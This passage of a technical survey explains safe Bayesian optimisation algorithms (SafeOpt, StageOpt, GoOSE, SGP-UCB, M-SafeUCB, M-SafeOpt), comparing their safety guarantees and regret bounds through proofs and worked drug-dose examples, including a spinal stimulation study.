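Two theorems cover the two stages. The one on expansion guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that every action is safe and that the certified set covers the $\varepsilon$-reachable set after $t^*$ rounds, where

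$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{nt^*}} \ \ge\ \frac{C_1\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

and $n$ is the number of safety functions. This is SafeOpt's condition again, and the proof follows the same lines.

When $n$ is greater than one, StageOpt's definitions of an expander and of the reachable set don't match. As written, an expander must be promising for all the constraints at once, whereas the reachable set, like SafeOpt-MC's, allows a different starting point for each constraint. An action that could certify $b$ under one constraint but not under another would therefore not count as an expander, and the search might never take the readings it needs there. The written proof deals with one safety function, for which the two definitions agree. SafeOpt-MC avoids the problem by requiring an expander to be promising for only one constraint.

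The theorem on optimisation concerns the $Y$ rounds after the switch. If $Y$ is large enough that

$$4\,\beta\,\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma_Y}{Y}} \ \le\ \zeta,$$

where $\beta$ is Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier at the end of the stage, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ at least one of the actions tried is within $\zeta$ of the best action in the expanded set. The left-hand side is a bound on GP-UCB's average regret over the stage, and therefore on the regret of the best action tried. The theorem does not identify which action that is, and noisy readings may leave some doubt.

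This condition doesn't depend on the size of the reachable set. With $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 5$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, it requires 64,000 rounds, while the same kind of calculation gave 350,000 for SafeOpt. By these worst-case bounds, certifying the safe region takes many more rounds than finding the best action within it.

In simulations, Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on a 25 × 25 grid, with either one safety function or three. For each setting they drew 30 combinations of objective and safety functions and ran both algorithms for 100 rounds from ten random seeds. StageOpt switched to optimisation once the safe region had not grown for ten rounds, or after 80 rounds at the latest. It enlarged the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good actions sooner, though the two performed similarly in the simplest setting. A third method, constrained expected improvement,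 had to be so conservative to match their level of safety that it failed to find the optimum.

The set-up probably favoured StageOpt. The safety functions had a tenth of the objective's amplitude, so the objective would tend to have the widest intervals, and SafeOpt's rule would spend trials on them that it could have used for expansion. Rescaling the functions, which *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* recommends in such cases, might have reduced StageOpt's advantage.

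### The spinal stimulation study

Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to choose electrode patterns for the electrical stimulation of a tetraplegic patient who was trying to regain the ability to grip. They ran 564 trials over 10 weeks with a 32-channel electrode, and set the frequency and amplitude of the stimulation by exhaustive search over a narrow range.

This study used a preference-based variant of StageOpt, which the second theorem does not cover. In this variant, the feedback on benefit is a comparison of the current pattern with the previous one instead of a numerical score. The safety readings are still numerical, so the guarantee of safe expansion could apply if the algorithm used valid constants $L_i$. The paper also describes a version of StageOpt that certifies actions using only the Gaussian process bounds, and it does not report whether the clinical team used that version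 or the one with Lipschitz constants.

The algorithm tried no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen. This is weak evidence for the safety guarantee, because it was one run with one patient. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the algorithm's choice of patterns. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that StageOpt's model assumes a patient's response to a given pattern stays the same over time, but this patient did gripping exercises for ten weeks, and some of the improvement may have come from recovery or practice.

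## Why does safe exploration not by itself give low regret?

The SafeOpt and StageOpt theorems guarantee safety and a good action in the end, but they don't limit how much benefit the algorithm gives up during the search. To certify new actions, the algorithm has to take readings where they reveal most about $g$, and these are often not the actions where $f$, and so the benefit, is high.

### Certifying actions and earning benefit

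In the dose example where benefit peaks at 0.25 and the largest safe dose is 0.39, suppose the dose can vary continuously. There is then always an uncertified dose just above the certified boundary, however far SafeOpt-MC has pushed it, so the boundary dose remains an expander. SafeOpt-MC favours wide intervals, and those at the boundary narrow only when it samples nearby, so it keeps returning there long after it has located the peak. If half the trials are at the boundary, and benefit there is 0.2 below the peak, the average regret stays at 0.1 per round indefinitely. On a grid of doses the expanders eventually run out, but this can take a very long time if the next dose is close to the threshold of the Lipschitz test.

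When Losalka and Scarlett compared M-SafeOpt with SafeOpt-MC on a simulated two-drug trial and a synthetic function, SafeOpt-MC kept sampling near the safe boundary, and its cumulative regret was not sublinear. It did well when they scored only its best guess for each $x$ and ignored the actions it had taken to find it.

Choosing actions by uncertainty can keep adding regret even when the algorithm already knows the safe set. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, give an example of this with a linear objective. A rule that always tries the most uncertain safe action cycles through the coordinate directions indefinitely. If three such actions have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, regret averages 0.5 per round in every cycle. SafeOpt would eventually drop the two worse actions unless they were expanders, so its lasting regret comes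 from the expanders.

The regret added by one expansion depends on how close $g$ is to the limit $h$. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and the confidence multiplier is 2. After $n$ readings of one action, the half-width of its interval is about $0.2/\sqrt n$. Showing that the action is safe takes about 400 readings if $g$ is 0.01 below $h$, and about 40,000 if it is 0.001 below. If these readings have to come from an action whose benefit is 0.2 below the best known, they add 80 to the regret in the first case and 8,000 in the second.

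An algorithm can't tell in advance which of these it is facing, or whether anything worthwhile lies beyond. In several dimensions, a certified set has a long edge, and one stretch of it may lead to a much better action while the rest leads to unsafe ground. If $g$ has no known structure, measurements inside the set may not reveal which stretch that is. An algorithm that gives up on a slow expansion may miss the best action and incur a fixed amount of regret in every later round, but one that continues may add regret without finding anything better.

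### The reachable optimum and the safe optimum

SafeOpt avoids this dilemma by measuring regret against the best action in the $\varepsilon$-reachable set. If $g$ is flat and within $\varepsilon$ of $h$ over some region, the search can't use the Lipschitz bound to expand from there, so the benchmark may exclude everything beyond that region.

For example, let $h = 1$, let benefit be $f(s) = s$, and let

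$$g(s) = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 2.4\,s & 0 \le s \le 0.2,\\ 0.98 & 0.2 \le s \le 0.9,\\ 0.98 + 2.4\,(s-0.9) & 0.9 \le s \le 1. \end{cases}$$

The constraint climbs quickly to 0.98, stays there over most of the range, and passes the limit at about 0.908, the largest safe dose. SafeOpt-MC starts from dose 0 with the correct constant $L = 2.4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. It can reach a dose $b$ from dose 0 if $0.5 + 0.05 + 2.4\,b \le 1$, so the first step ends at 0.1875. The value of $g$ at that dose is 0.95, and adding $\varepsilon$ brings it to the limit of 1, which leaves no margin for another step.

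| | Dose | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Best $\varepsilon$-reachable action | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Best safe action | 0.91 | 0.91 |

An algorithm that settles at dose 0.19 meets SafeOpt-MC's guarantee but loses 0.72 per round compared with the best safe dose. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 lets the search cross this plateau in about 170 steps, though the number of rounds in the theorem is at least 25 times larger. But a plateau at 0.995 would stop the search with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in the same way, and no fixed $\varepsilon$ works for every $g$.

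SafeOpt needs no minimum growth of the constraint because its benchmark already excludes the doses its search can't reach. If the constraint's slope were at least $L'_g$, the range of doses where the constraint is within $\varepsilon$ of its limit would be at most $\varepsilon/L'_g$ long, but SafeOpt's proof doesn't need that bound.

### GoOSE: expanding only towards suggested actions

One way to save trials is to expand the certified set only when the optimiser proposes an action outside it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, which does this as an add-on to an existing optimiser that ignores safety, such as GP-UCB. GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of actions it can already certify by Lipschitz steps, and an optimistic set of actions it could still certify if $g$ turned out as low as the confidence bounds allow.

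The optimiser suggests an action from the optimistic set. If the action is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE tries it. If not, GoOSE takes safety readings at certified actions that could help to certify the suggestion, or an action on the way to it. It continues until it has certified the suggestion or shown that readings of accuracy $\varepsilon$ can't certify it. In the second case, it removes the suggestion from the optimistic set and the optimiser suggests another. In the dose example, once GP-UCB has settled on doses near 0.25, GoOSE doesn't need to go back to the boundary at 0.39.

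Turchetta and colleagues prove that every action is safe with high probability and that the number of safety readings is at most a $t^*$ of the same form as SafeOpt's. They also prove that the optimiser ends up suggesting the same actions as if it had known from the start a safe set containing at least everything $\varepsilon$-reachable. An optimiser with sublinear regret therefore still has sublinear regret on this set, apart from at most $t^*$ safety readings.

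That guarantee does bound regret, but it has two limitations. GoOSE takes fewer readings in practice than a search that maps the whole reachable region, but in the worst case it may need as many, so the bound doesn't reflect the saving. Regret is also still measured against the $\varepsilon$-reachable optimum, so in the plateau example the theorem doesn't require GoOSE to get past dose 0.19.

In tests on 40 random one-variable functions and ten random two-variable functions, GoOSE had lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The difference was clearer with two variables, where more of the boundary is irrelevant to the optimum. These tests used the same function for $f$ and $g$ and certified actions as safe directly from the confidence intervals, without a Lipschitz constant.

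### SGP-UCB: learn the constraint first, then optimise

Amani and colleagues wanted a benchmark that doesn't depend on where the search starts. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, was the first for safe Gaussian process optimisation with a sublinear bound on cumulative regret. It assumes that $f$ and $g$ are random draws from Gaussian processes with known kernels, and it works in two phases:

1. For the first $T'$ rounds, it tries seed actions at random.
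2. From then on, it certifies every action whose own upper confidence bound for $g$ is at most $h$, and tries the certified action with the highest upper confidence bound for $f$.

The algorithm uses no Lipschitz constant and has no expanders. The first phase never leaves the seed set, so readings there have to reveal enough about $g$ everywhere else. The benchmark is the best action $a_\varepsilon$ with a safety margin of $\varepsilon$, that is, with $g(a_\varepsilon) \le h-\varepsilon$, whether or not a safe path connects it to the seeds. The margin is what allows SGP-UCB to certify this action. While the confidence bounds hold,

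$$\text{UCB}(a_\varepsilon) \;\le\; g(a_\varepsilon) + 2\beta\,\sigma_g(a_\varepsilon) \;\le\; h - \varepsilon + 2\beta\,\sigma_g(a_\varepsilon),$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the posterior standard deviation for $g$. The certified set therefore includes $a_\varepsilon$ as soon as $2\beta\,\sigma_g(a_\varepsilon) \le \varepsilon$.

Whether seed readings can bring $\sigma_g$ down that far depends on the kernel. Some kernels have the form $k(a,b) = \varphi(a)^\top\varphi(b)$, where $\varphi(a)$ is a list of $m$ features of the action. For a linear kernel, the features are just the coordinates. Let $\lambda_-$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\varphi(a)\varphi(a)^\top$ over the seed set. It is positive when the seeds' feature vectors span the whole feature space, and random seed readings then reduce the uncertainty about $g$ in every direction. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the first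 phase has to last

$$T' = \max\left\{ \frac{8\,\sigma^2\beta_T^2}{\lambda_-\,\varepsilon^2},\ \ \frac{8}{\lambda_-}\ln\frac{m}{\delta} \right\}$$

rounds. The regret against $a_\varepsilon$ is then, with probability at least $1-3\delta$,

$$R_T \ \le\ D\,T' + \beta_T\sqrt{C_1\,T\,\gamma_T}.$$

$D$ is a high-probability bound on the difference between any two values of $f$, and $C_1$ is the same constant as in SafeOpt's theorem. The first term bounds the regret from the first phase, when every round may incur the largest possible regret. The second is the usual bound for GP-UCB. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ and a finite number of features, $T'$ grows only logarithmically with $T$, so the total is sublinear for the usual kernels.

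$T'$ depends heavily on the quality of the seed set. For example, with a linear kernel in two dimensions, two seed actions of length 1, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a multiplier of 2, seeds at right angles give $\lambda_- = 0.5$ and $T' = 64$. Placing the seeds 10 degrees apart lowers $\lambda_-$ to about 0.008 and raises $T'$ to about 4,200.

Cutting the safety margin $\varepsilon$ by a factor of ten makes the first term in the maximum 100 times larger. Suppose the margin adds regret of $c\,\varepsilon$ per round relative to the true safe optimum, for some constant $c$. Over $T$ rounds, this adds $c\,\varepsilon\,T$ to a first-phase regret of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. The best $\varepsilon$ is then of order $T^{-1/3}$, which gives total regret of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. But SGP-UCB's assumptions don't make the regret from the margin proportional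 to $\varepsilon$. In the plateau example, a margin of 0.05 adds regret of 0.72 per round.

Kernels such as the squared exponential have infinitely many features. Amani and colleagues approximate such kernels with finitely many features, and the seed set must contain at least that many suitable actions. For the squared exponential kernel with $d$ variables, the number is of order $(d+\log(T/\varepsilon))^d$. The theorem assumes that the smallest eigenvalue for the approximate features is positive, but the approximation has to become more accurate as $T$ grows, which takes more features and can make that eigenvalue much smaller. If it shrinks as fast as $1/T$ or faster, the first phase takes up the whole run.

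For rougher kernels the approach can fail outright, as Losalka and Scarlett (2023) show in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*. The Matérn function class includes bumps that are exactly zero outside a small region. Suppose the seed set covers most of the domain, and $g$ is zero and safe throughout it. Outside the seed set, $g$ may have an upward bump that exceeds the safety limit or a downward one that doesn't, and readings from the seed set can't distinguish the two, however many are taken. In their later paper, Losalka and Scarlett call this approach "one-shot" expansion and consider it suitable only for finite-dimensional or extremely smooth kernels. SafeOpt handles rough functions better because it takes new readings at the edge of the safe set after each enlargement.

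The experiments by Amani and colleagues fit this criticism. They used 100 actions in two dimensions, 500 rounds and 30 random problems for each range of seed-set sizes. With 21 to 25 seeds, SGP-UCB had lower regret than SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt, whose reachable sets didn't include the best action. With 11 to 20 seeds, StageOpt did well by comparison, and with ten or fewer, SGP-UCB did poorly. SGP-UCB therefore needed about a fifth of all the actions to be known to be safe at the outset. A version of SGP-UCB without the first phase had almost linear regret at every seed-set size, because it never expanded its safe set properly.

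### M-SafeUCB: the constraint is also the objective

If benefit rises with toxicity, as in the usual reasoning about chemotherapy, certifying and earning pull in the same direction. The best safe dose is at the edge of the safe range, which is also where the search has to take readings to move the certified boundary. M-SafeUCB, the algorithm in Losalka and Scarlett's 2023 paper, is for problems of this kind. A single function $g$ is both the quantity to maximise and the quantity that must stay at or below $h$. It never decreases with $s$, it may vary in any way with $x$ within its norm bound, $s=0$ is safe for every $x$, and $g$ exceeds $h$ somewhere. The regret in round $t$ is

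$$r_t = h - g(s_t,x_t).$$

Each round has three steps:

1. For every $x$, find the largest $s$ at which the upper confidence bound equals $h$. If the bound is above $h$ for every $s$, use $s=0$. If it is below $h$ for every $s$, leave this $x$ out, because all its actions are certified.
2. Among the resulting candidates, one for each remaining $x$, try the one with the largest posterior standard deviation.
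3. Add the reading and update the model.

Every candidate is safe as long as the confidence bounds hold, and so is every smaller $s$ for the same $x$, because $g$ is no larger there. The algorithm doesn't need a Lipschitz constant or a list of expanders, because it can expand the safe set only by raising $s$.

The regret proof takes a few lines. The upper confidence bound at the chosen action is at least $h$, and $g$ can't be further below that bound than the full width of the interval. So

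$$r_t = h - g(s_t,x_t) \;\le\; \text{UCB}_{t-1}(s_t,x_t) - g(s_t,x_t) \;\le\; 2\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(s_t,x_t).$$

For example, suppose the toxicity limit is 0.3, the multiplier is 2.4 and the posterior standard deviation at the chosen dose is 0.02. The interval runs from 0.204 to 0.3, so toxicity is at most 0.096 below the limit. If the interval is wide, the reading is informative, and if it is narrow, the loss is small. Adding up the rounds and using the standard bound on the sum of the standard deviations gives

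$$R_T \;\le\; 2\beta_T\sum_{t=1}^T \sigma_{t-1}(s_t,x_t) \;\le\; 2\beta_T\sqrt{4(T+2)\,\gamma_T}.$$

This has the same order, $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, as GP-UCB's regret without a safety constraint. Methods with a better dependence on $\gamma_T$ exist for the unconstrained problem, but Losalka and Scarlett explain that some of them work in a few large batches. A safe search can't confidently expand its certified set until a batch ends, so it may expand the set too rarely to reach the boundary.

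The proof uses no minimum growth rate because it measures loss in units of $g$. In the plateau example, an algorithm stuck at dose 0.2 has $g = 0.98$. If $g$ is also the objective, the algorithm loses only 0.02 per round, even though the largest safe dose is more than four times as high. With the earlier benefit function $f(s)=s$, it loses 0.71 per round at the same dose.

The rule of choosing the most uncertain candidate stops the algorithm from keeping its regret low by treating only one value of $x$, and it leads to a second theorem. After $T$ rounds, M-SafeUCB reports a safe boundary $\hat s(x)$ for every $x$, using the lowest upper confidence bound from any round. With probability at least $1-\delta$, wherever the reported boundary is below the top of the range,

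$$h - g(\hat s(x),x) \;\le\; 2\beta_T\sqrt{8\gamma_T/T} \quad\text{for every such } x \text{ at once.}$$

To see why, fix such an $x$. Its final boundary is at least as high as its candidate in any round, so by monotonicity its shortfall from $h$ is no larger than that candidate's. The candidate's shortfall is at most the value of $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}$ at the candidate, which is no larger than the value at the action the algorithm chose. Averaging over all rounds gives the bound. This bound is also in units of $g$, so where $g$ is nearly flat, the reported dose may still be far below the largest safe one.

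Unlike SafeOpt's condition, this bound doesn't depend on the number of actions and also holds for continuous $x$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 5$, it gives 64,000 rounds for an error of 0.1, however many actions there are. SafeOpt's condition gives 350,000 rounds for 100 reachable actions and about 35 million for 10,000. Part of this difference arises because SafeOpt's theorem is loose. Losalka and Scarlett note that its guarantee is slightly worse than that of a nearly trivial method, which samples every known safe action until its value is accurate enough, then takes Lipschitz steps and repeats.

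Their experiments show that algorithms can identify the safe region about equally well and still differ in regret. One experiment simulated toxicity that rises with dose and age, using a grid of 200 doses by 200 ages, 100 rounds and five repetitions. M-SafeUCB, SafeOpt and PredVar, which always tries the most uncertain action known to be safe, all stayed safe and identified the safe region about equally well. PredVar had higher regret than the others, and M-SafeUCB tended to have the lowest. On a simulated pendulum, SafeOpt matched M-SafeUCB's regret but took much longer to compute. These tests used noise-free readings, so they are little guide to how long the search would take in a real trial.

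If benefit is a separate function $f$, M-SafeUCB can still map the safe boundary of $g$ and pass the result to an optimiser for $f$, as Losalka and Scarlett suggest. In a later paper, they warn that the mapping may already incur high regret. In the dose example, M-SafeUCB would keep giving patients doses near the certified boundary even after that boundary had passed 0.25, the dose with the highest benefit.

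## How do the two growth bounds produce a regret guarantee?

Losalka and Scarlett designed M-SafeOpt for problems in which benefit $f$ and toxicity $g$ are different functions. The algorithm raises the certified boundary only where a higher dose could be safe and better than the best dose found so far. To check this, it uses the minimum constraint growth $L'_g$, which limits how far above the boundary a safe dose can be, and the objective growth bound $L_f$, which limits how much more benefit that dose could give.

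Toxicity must increase with $s$ for every $x$, while benefit can have any shape that its norm bound and $L_f$ allow. As before, $s=0$ is safe for every $x$, the norm bounds are known and the noise is sub-Gaussian. The user also supplies valid values of $L_f$ and $L'_g$.

### One round of M-SafeOpt

Each round has six steps. All the confidence bounds come from the readings taken in earlier rounds.

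1. For every $x$, find the certified boundary $b_t(x)$, the largest $s$ at which the upper confidence bound for $g$ is at most $h$. If there is no such $s$, use $b_t(x)=0$. Every smaller $s$ with the same $x$ is safe too, because toxicity is lower there.

2. Find the largest $s$ that might still be safe:
$$\bar s_t(x) = \max\{\, s \in [b_t(x),1] : \text{LCB}^g(b_t(x),x) + L'_g\,(s-b_t(x)) \le h \,\}.$$
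This starts from the lowest plausible toxicity at the boundary and lets it rise as slowly as $L'_g$ allows.

3. Let $F_t$ be the highest lower confidence bound for $f$ among the certified actions, which is the benefit the algorithm can already be sure of. List the boundary action $(b_t(x),x)$ as an expander if
$$\text{UCB}^f(b_t(x),x) + L_f\,\big(\bar s_t(x)-b_t(x)\big) > F_t .$$

4. For every $x$, list the certified $s$ with the highest upper confidence bound for $f$ as a potential maximiser.

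5. Drop $x$ from the search if its boundary action fails the test in step 3 and its potential maximiser has an upper confidence bound for $f$ below $F_t$.

6. Among the listed actions for the remaining values of $x$, try the most uncertain one. For a potential maximiser, the uncertainty is the half-width $\beta^f\sigma^f$ of the interval for $f$. For an expander, it is the larger of $\beta^f\sigma^f$ and $\beta^g\sigma^g$.

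Only the first step determines which actions are safe, and it uses neither growth bound. An invalid $L_f$ or $L'_g$ can therefore make the algorithm miss a good dose, but the algorithm won't try an unsafe one because of this. In SafeOpt, an invalid Lipschitz constant can lead to unsafe actions.

Suppose a trial combines the main drug with one of two companion drugs, A or B. The toxicity limit is 0.3, $L_f = 2$ and $L'_g = 0.5$. With companion A, the certified boundary is at dose 0.3, where the interval for toxicity runs from 0.2 to 0.3. If toxicity there is 0.2 and rises by 0.5 per unit, it reaches the limit at dose 0.5. The upper confidence bound for benefit at dose 0.3 is 0.4, so a dose of 0.5 could give as much as $0.4 + 2\times 0.2 = 0.8$. If companion B already guarantees a benefit of 0.6, a higher dose with A could still do better, so A's boundary dose is an expander.

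Further readings move A's boundary to 0.36 and narrow the interval there to between 0.28 and 0.30. The highest dose that could be safe is now 0.40. If the upper confidence bound for benefit at dose 0.36 is 0.45, no safe dose above 0.36 can give a benefit of more than $0.45+2\times0.04 = 0.53$. That is below 0.6, so the algorithm stops trying to raise the dose with A. It drops A altogether if none of A's certified doses could give a benefit of 0.6.

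### From the width of an interval to lost benefit

Fix $x$, and let $b$ be its certified boundary. If $b$ is below the top of the range, the upper confidence bound for toxicity at $b$ is at least $h$. If the interval has width $w$, true toxicity at $b$ is then at least $h-w$. Now let $s$ be any safe dose above $b$. Toxicity at $s$ is at most $h$, so

$$L'_g\,(s-b) \;\le\; g(s,x)-g(b,x) \;\le\; h-(h-w) \;=\; w .$$

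Dividing by $L'_g$ limits the missing distance in dose, and $L_f$ converts that distance into benefit:

$$s-b \;\le\; \frac{w}{L'_g}, \qquad f(s,x)-f(b,x) \;\le\; L_f\,(s-b) \;\le\; \frac{L_f}{L'_g}\,w .$$

With $L_f=2$, $L'_g=0.5$ and $w=0.1$, the boundary is at most 0.2 below the largest safe dose, and stopping there loses at most 0.4 of benefit. If $L'_g$ is only 0.05, the same interval limits the distance only to 2, twice the whole range of doses, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the limit to 0.2 again would require an interval ten times narrower, which takes about 100 times as many readings.

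Each constant needs to bound the rate of change in only one direction. If benefit falls at doses above the certified boundary, staying below the boundary loses nothing, so $L_f$ doesn't need to limit how fast benefit falls. If toxicity rises much faster than $L'_g$, the largest safe dose is closer to the certified boundary than the bound implies.

This also shows what M-SafeOpt does in the earlier example, where benefit peaks at dose 0.25 and is 0.2 lower at the largest safe dose. Suppose $L_f/L'_g = 4$ and the intervals for benefit and toxicity at the boundary, and for benefit at the peak, all have width $w$. The boundary dose stops being an expander at the latest when $w+4w+w \le 0.2$, which requires $w$ to be about 0.033. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a confidence multiplier of 2, this takes about 144 readings near the boundary, which add about 29 to the regret. In the same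 example, SafeOpt-MC lost 0.1 per round indefinitely. In theory the multiplier $\beta$ keeps growing slowly, so M-SafeOpt may occasionally have to return to the boundary, but its regret bound implies that the share of such rounds tends to zero.

### From one round to the whole run

The inequality above limits the loss at the best $x$, written $x_*$, by the width of the interval at the boundary for $x_*$. But an algorithm that always chose the action with the highest upper confidence bound for benefit might never take readings at that boundary, and the interval might never narrow. M-SafeOpt avoids this by choosing the most uncertain candidate. If $u_t$ is the uncertainty at the chosen action, every interval that counts towards the choice, at any candidate, is at most $2u_t$ wide.

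Write $\kappa = L_f/L'_g$, and suppose that the confidence bounds hold. The best safe action can't be much better than $F_t$, the benefit already guaranteed. If $s_*$ is above the certified boundary $b_*$ for $x_*$, it is no higher than $\bar s_t(x_*)$, so the boundary action passes the expander test, apart from exact ties. Both of its intervals are therefore at most $2u_t$ wide, and

$$f(s_*,x_*) \;\le\; f(b_*,x_*) + 2\kappa u_t \;\le\; F_t + 2u_t + 2\kappa u_t .$$

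The second inequality holds because the lower confidence bound for $f$ at the boundary is at most $F_t$. If $s_*$ is already certified, the term with $\kappa$ disappears.

The action that the algorithm tries can't be much worse than $F_t$ either. It is on the list because its own upper confidence bound for $f$ is at least $F_t$, or because benefit above the boundary for the same $x$ might exceed $F_t$. In the second case, the allowance for that rise is at most $2\kappa u_t$. So in both cases

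$$f(s_t,x_t) \;\ge\; F_t - 2u_t - 2\kappa u_t .$$

Subtracting gives a regret of at most $4(1+\kappa)\,u_t$ in round $t$. Losalka and Scarlett split the gap into three parts and obtain the larger factor $8+6\kappa$, which has the same order.

Trying a very uncertain action may cost a lot, but it also teaches the algorithm a lot. $u_t$ is at most $\beta^f\sigma^f + \beta^g\sigma^g$ at the chosen action, and over $T$ rounds the standard deviations for each function add up to at most a constant times $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. The total uncertainty about each function is therefore at most of order

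$$U_f = \beta_T^f\sqrt{T\gamma_T^f} \quad\text{for benefit and}\quad U_g = \beta_T^g\sqrt{T\gamma_T^g} \quad\text{for toxicity},$$

where the superscripts show which function each multiplier and information gain belongs to. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret then satisfies

$$R_T = O\!\left(\Big(1+\frac{L_f}{L'_g}\Big)\big(U_f+U_g\big)\right).$$

The regret is measured against the best safe action anywhere, whereas SafeOpt's benchmark is the best reachable safe action, which can be worse.

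The bound is still far too loose for planning a trial. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=5$ for both functions and a ratio of 4, the bound, which includes the factor $4(1+\kappa)$, guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after about 13 million rounds. The same calculation for M-SafeUCB, which measures its loss in toxicity, gives about 32,000 rounds. The required number of rounds grows with the square of $1+\kappa$.

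Losalka and Scarlett also adapt the algorithm to find a good dose for every $x$, such as every patient age. This version can't drop any $x$, because a high benefit at one age is no reason to stop looking for a better dose at another. The expander test compares a boundary dose with the best guaranteed benefit for the same $x$. The two sums described earlier for this goal, the loss from the doses given and the largest gap over all $x$, both satisfy a bound of the same form as the bound on $R_T$. The factors in the proof are smaller, at $4+2\kappa$ and $2+2\kappa$, partly because different values of $x$ are not compared.

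If benefit also increases with $s$, the best safe dose for each $x$ is at the safe boundary. The algorithm then tries only boundary actions and needs no list of potential maximisers.

### Comparing benefit with toxicity

M-SafeOpt chooses an action by comparing intervals for benefit with intervals for toxicity, so its choice depends on the units of measurement, as it does in SafeOpt-MC. For example, recording toxicity as a percentage of patients instead of a fraction can change which doses the algorithm tries.

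Losalka and Scarlett give a version without this problem. For expanders, it replaces the uncertainty with

$$\max\Big\{\beta^f\sigma^f,\ \frac{L_f}{L'_g}\,\beta^g\sigma^g\Big\}.$$

The ratio converts uncertainty about toxicity into the benefit that might be at stake. Now let $u_t$ be this converted uncertainty at the chosen action. In the proof above, each term $2\kappa u_t$ becomes $2u_t$, so the loss in a round is at most $8u_t$. Adding up the rounds gives

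$$R_T = O\!\left(U_f + \frac{L_f}{L'_g}\,U_g\right).$$

The ratio now multiplies only the toxicity term. Losalka and Scarlett support this form with a rescaling argument. Multiplying $f$, its norm bound and its noise by $c$ gives an equivalent problem in which all regrets are $c$ times as large, so a sensible bound should also grow by a factor of $c$. Multiplying $g$, $h$ and the corresponding constants by $c$ leaves the regret unchanged, so the bound shouldn't change either.

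In the table below, $U_f$ and $U_g$ both start at 1 and the ratio starts at 4. The table omits constant factors, and its last two columns give the bounds in the original units of benefit.

| Units | Ratio | Original bound | Refined bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recorded as shares | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Toxicity as a percentage | 0.04 | 105 | 5 |
| Benefit as a percentage | 400 | 405 | 5 |

The refined rule is equivalent to running the original algorithm with toxicity rescaled so that $L'_g$ equals $L_f$. Losalka and Scarlett still use the original rule in their main theorems and experiments, because the refined rule depends more heavily on two constants that may be hard to estimate.

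### The ratio as the price of a stricter limit

The ratio also has a meaning outside the algorithm. Fix $x$, and let $V(h)$ be the largest benefit available when toxicity must not exceed $h$. If the best dose $s_*$ is exactly at the limit and both functions are smooth, raising $h$ by a small amount $\Delta$ allows the dose to rise by about $\Delta/g'(s_*)$, and benefit rises by $f'(s_*)$ times that. So

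$$V'(h) = \frac{f'(s_*)}{g'(s_*)} \;\le\; \frac{L_f}{L'_g},$$

where the primes on $f$ and $g$ denote slopes in $s$. In constrained optimisation, $V'(h)$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the safety constraint: the gain in benefit per unit by which the limit is relaxed. The same formula holds when $x$ is also free, as long as the optimum varies smoothly with $h$. If the best dose is well below the limit, relaxing the limit gains nothing and the multiplier is zero.

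Suppose the toxicity curve is again $g(s)=1/(1+e^{4-8s})$ and the benefit is $f(s) = 1-(s-0.6)^2/0.36$, which rises from 0 at dose 0 to 1 at dose 0.6. The tightest valid constants are $L_f \approx 3.33$ and $L'_g\approx 0.14$, and their ratio is about 24.

| Toxicity limit | Largest safe dose | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 0 | 24 |
| 0.083 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

At a toxicity limit of 0.3, the multiplier gives an estimated gain in benefit of about 0.0068 for allowing one more percentage point of toxicity, and the exact gain is 0.0067. The ratio of 24 equals the multiplier only at dose 0, where benefit rises fastest and toxicity rises most slowly. The curves' behaviour at dose 0 matters little to a safe search near dose 0.39, but the two constants have to hold over the whole range.

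The worst-case ratio can therefore overstate the loss considerably. If the certified boundary is at the dose where toxicity is 0.2, which is 0.1 below the limit, moving up to the largest safe dose would add 0.09 to the benefit. This real loss of 0.09 is the multiplier averaged over limits from 0.2 to 0.3, times 0.1. The bound $(L_f/L'_g)\,w$ with $w = 0.1$ allows a loss of 2.4, more than twice the drug's entire benefit. When the ratio is large, these two constants can't rule out a large loss, but the real loss may still be small.

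### Rates for common kernels

The ratio changes the bound's constant factor but not how fast the bound grows with $T$. That growth depends on the kernels of $f$ and $g$, and if they differ, the faster-growing term sets the rate. With Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier, each term has order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, as for GP-UCB.

Let $D$ be the total number of controlled variables, including $s$. The two-drug trial has $D=2$, although only one of the variables belongs to $x$. For the squared exponential kernel, the growth rate of $\gamma_T$ that Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov established gives regret of order

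$$\Big(1+\frac{L_f}{L'_g}\Big)\sqrt T\;\frac{(\log T)^{D+1}}{(\log\log T)^{D}} .$$

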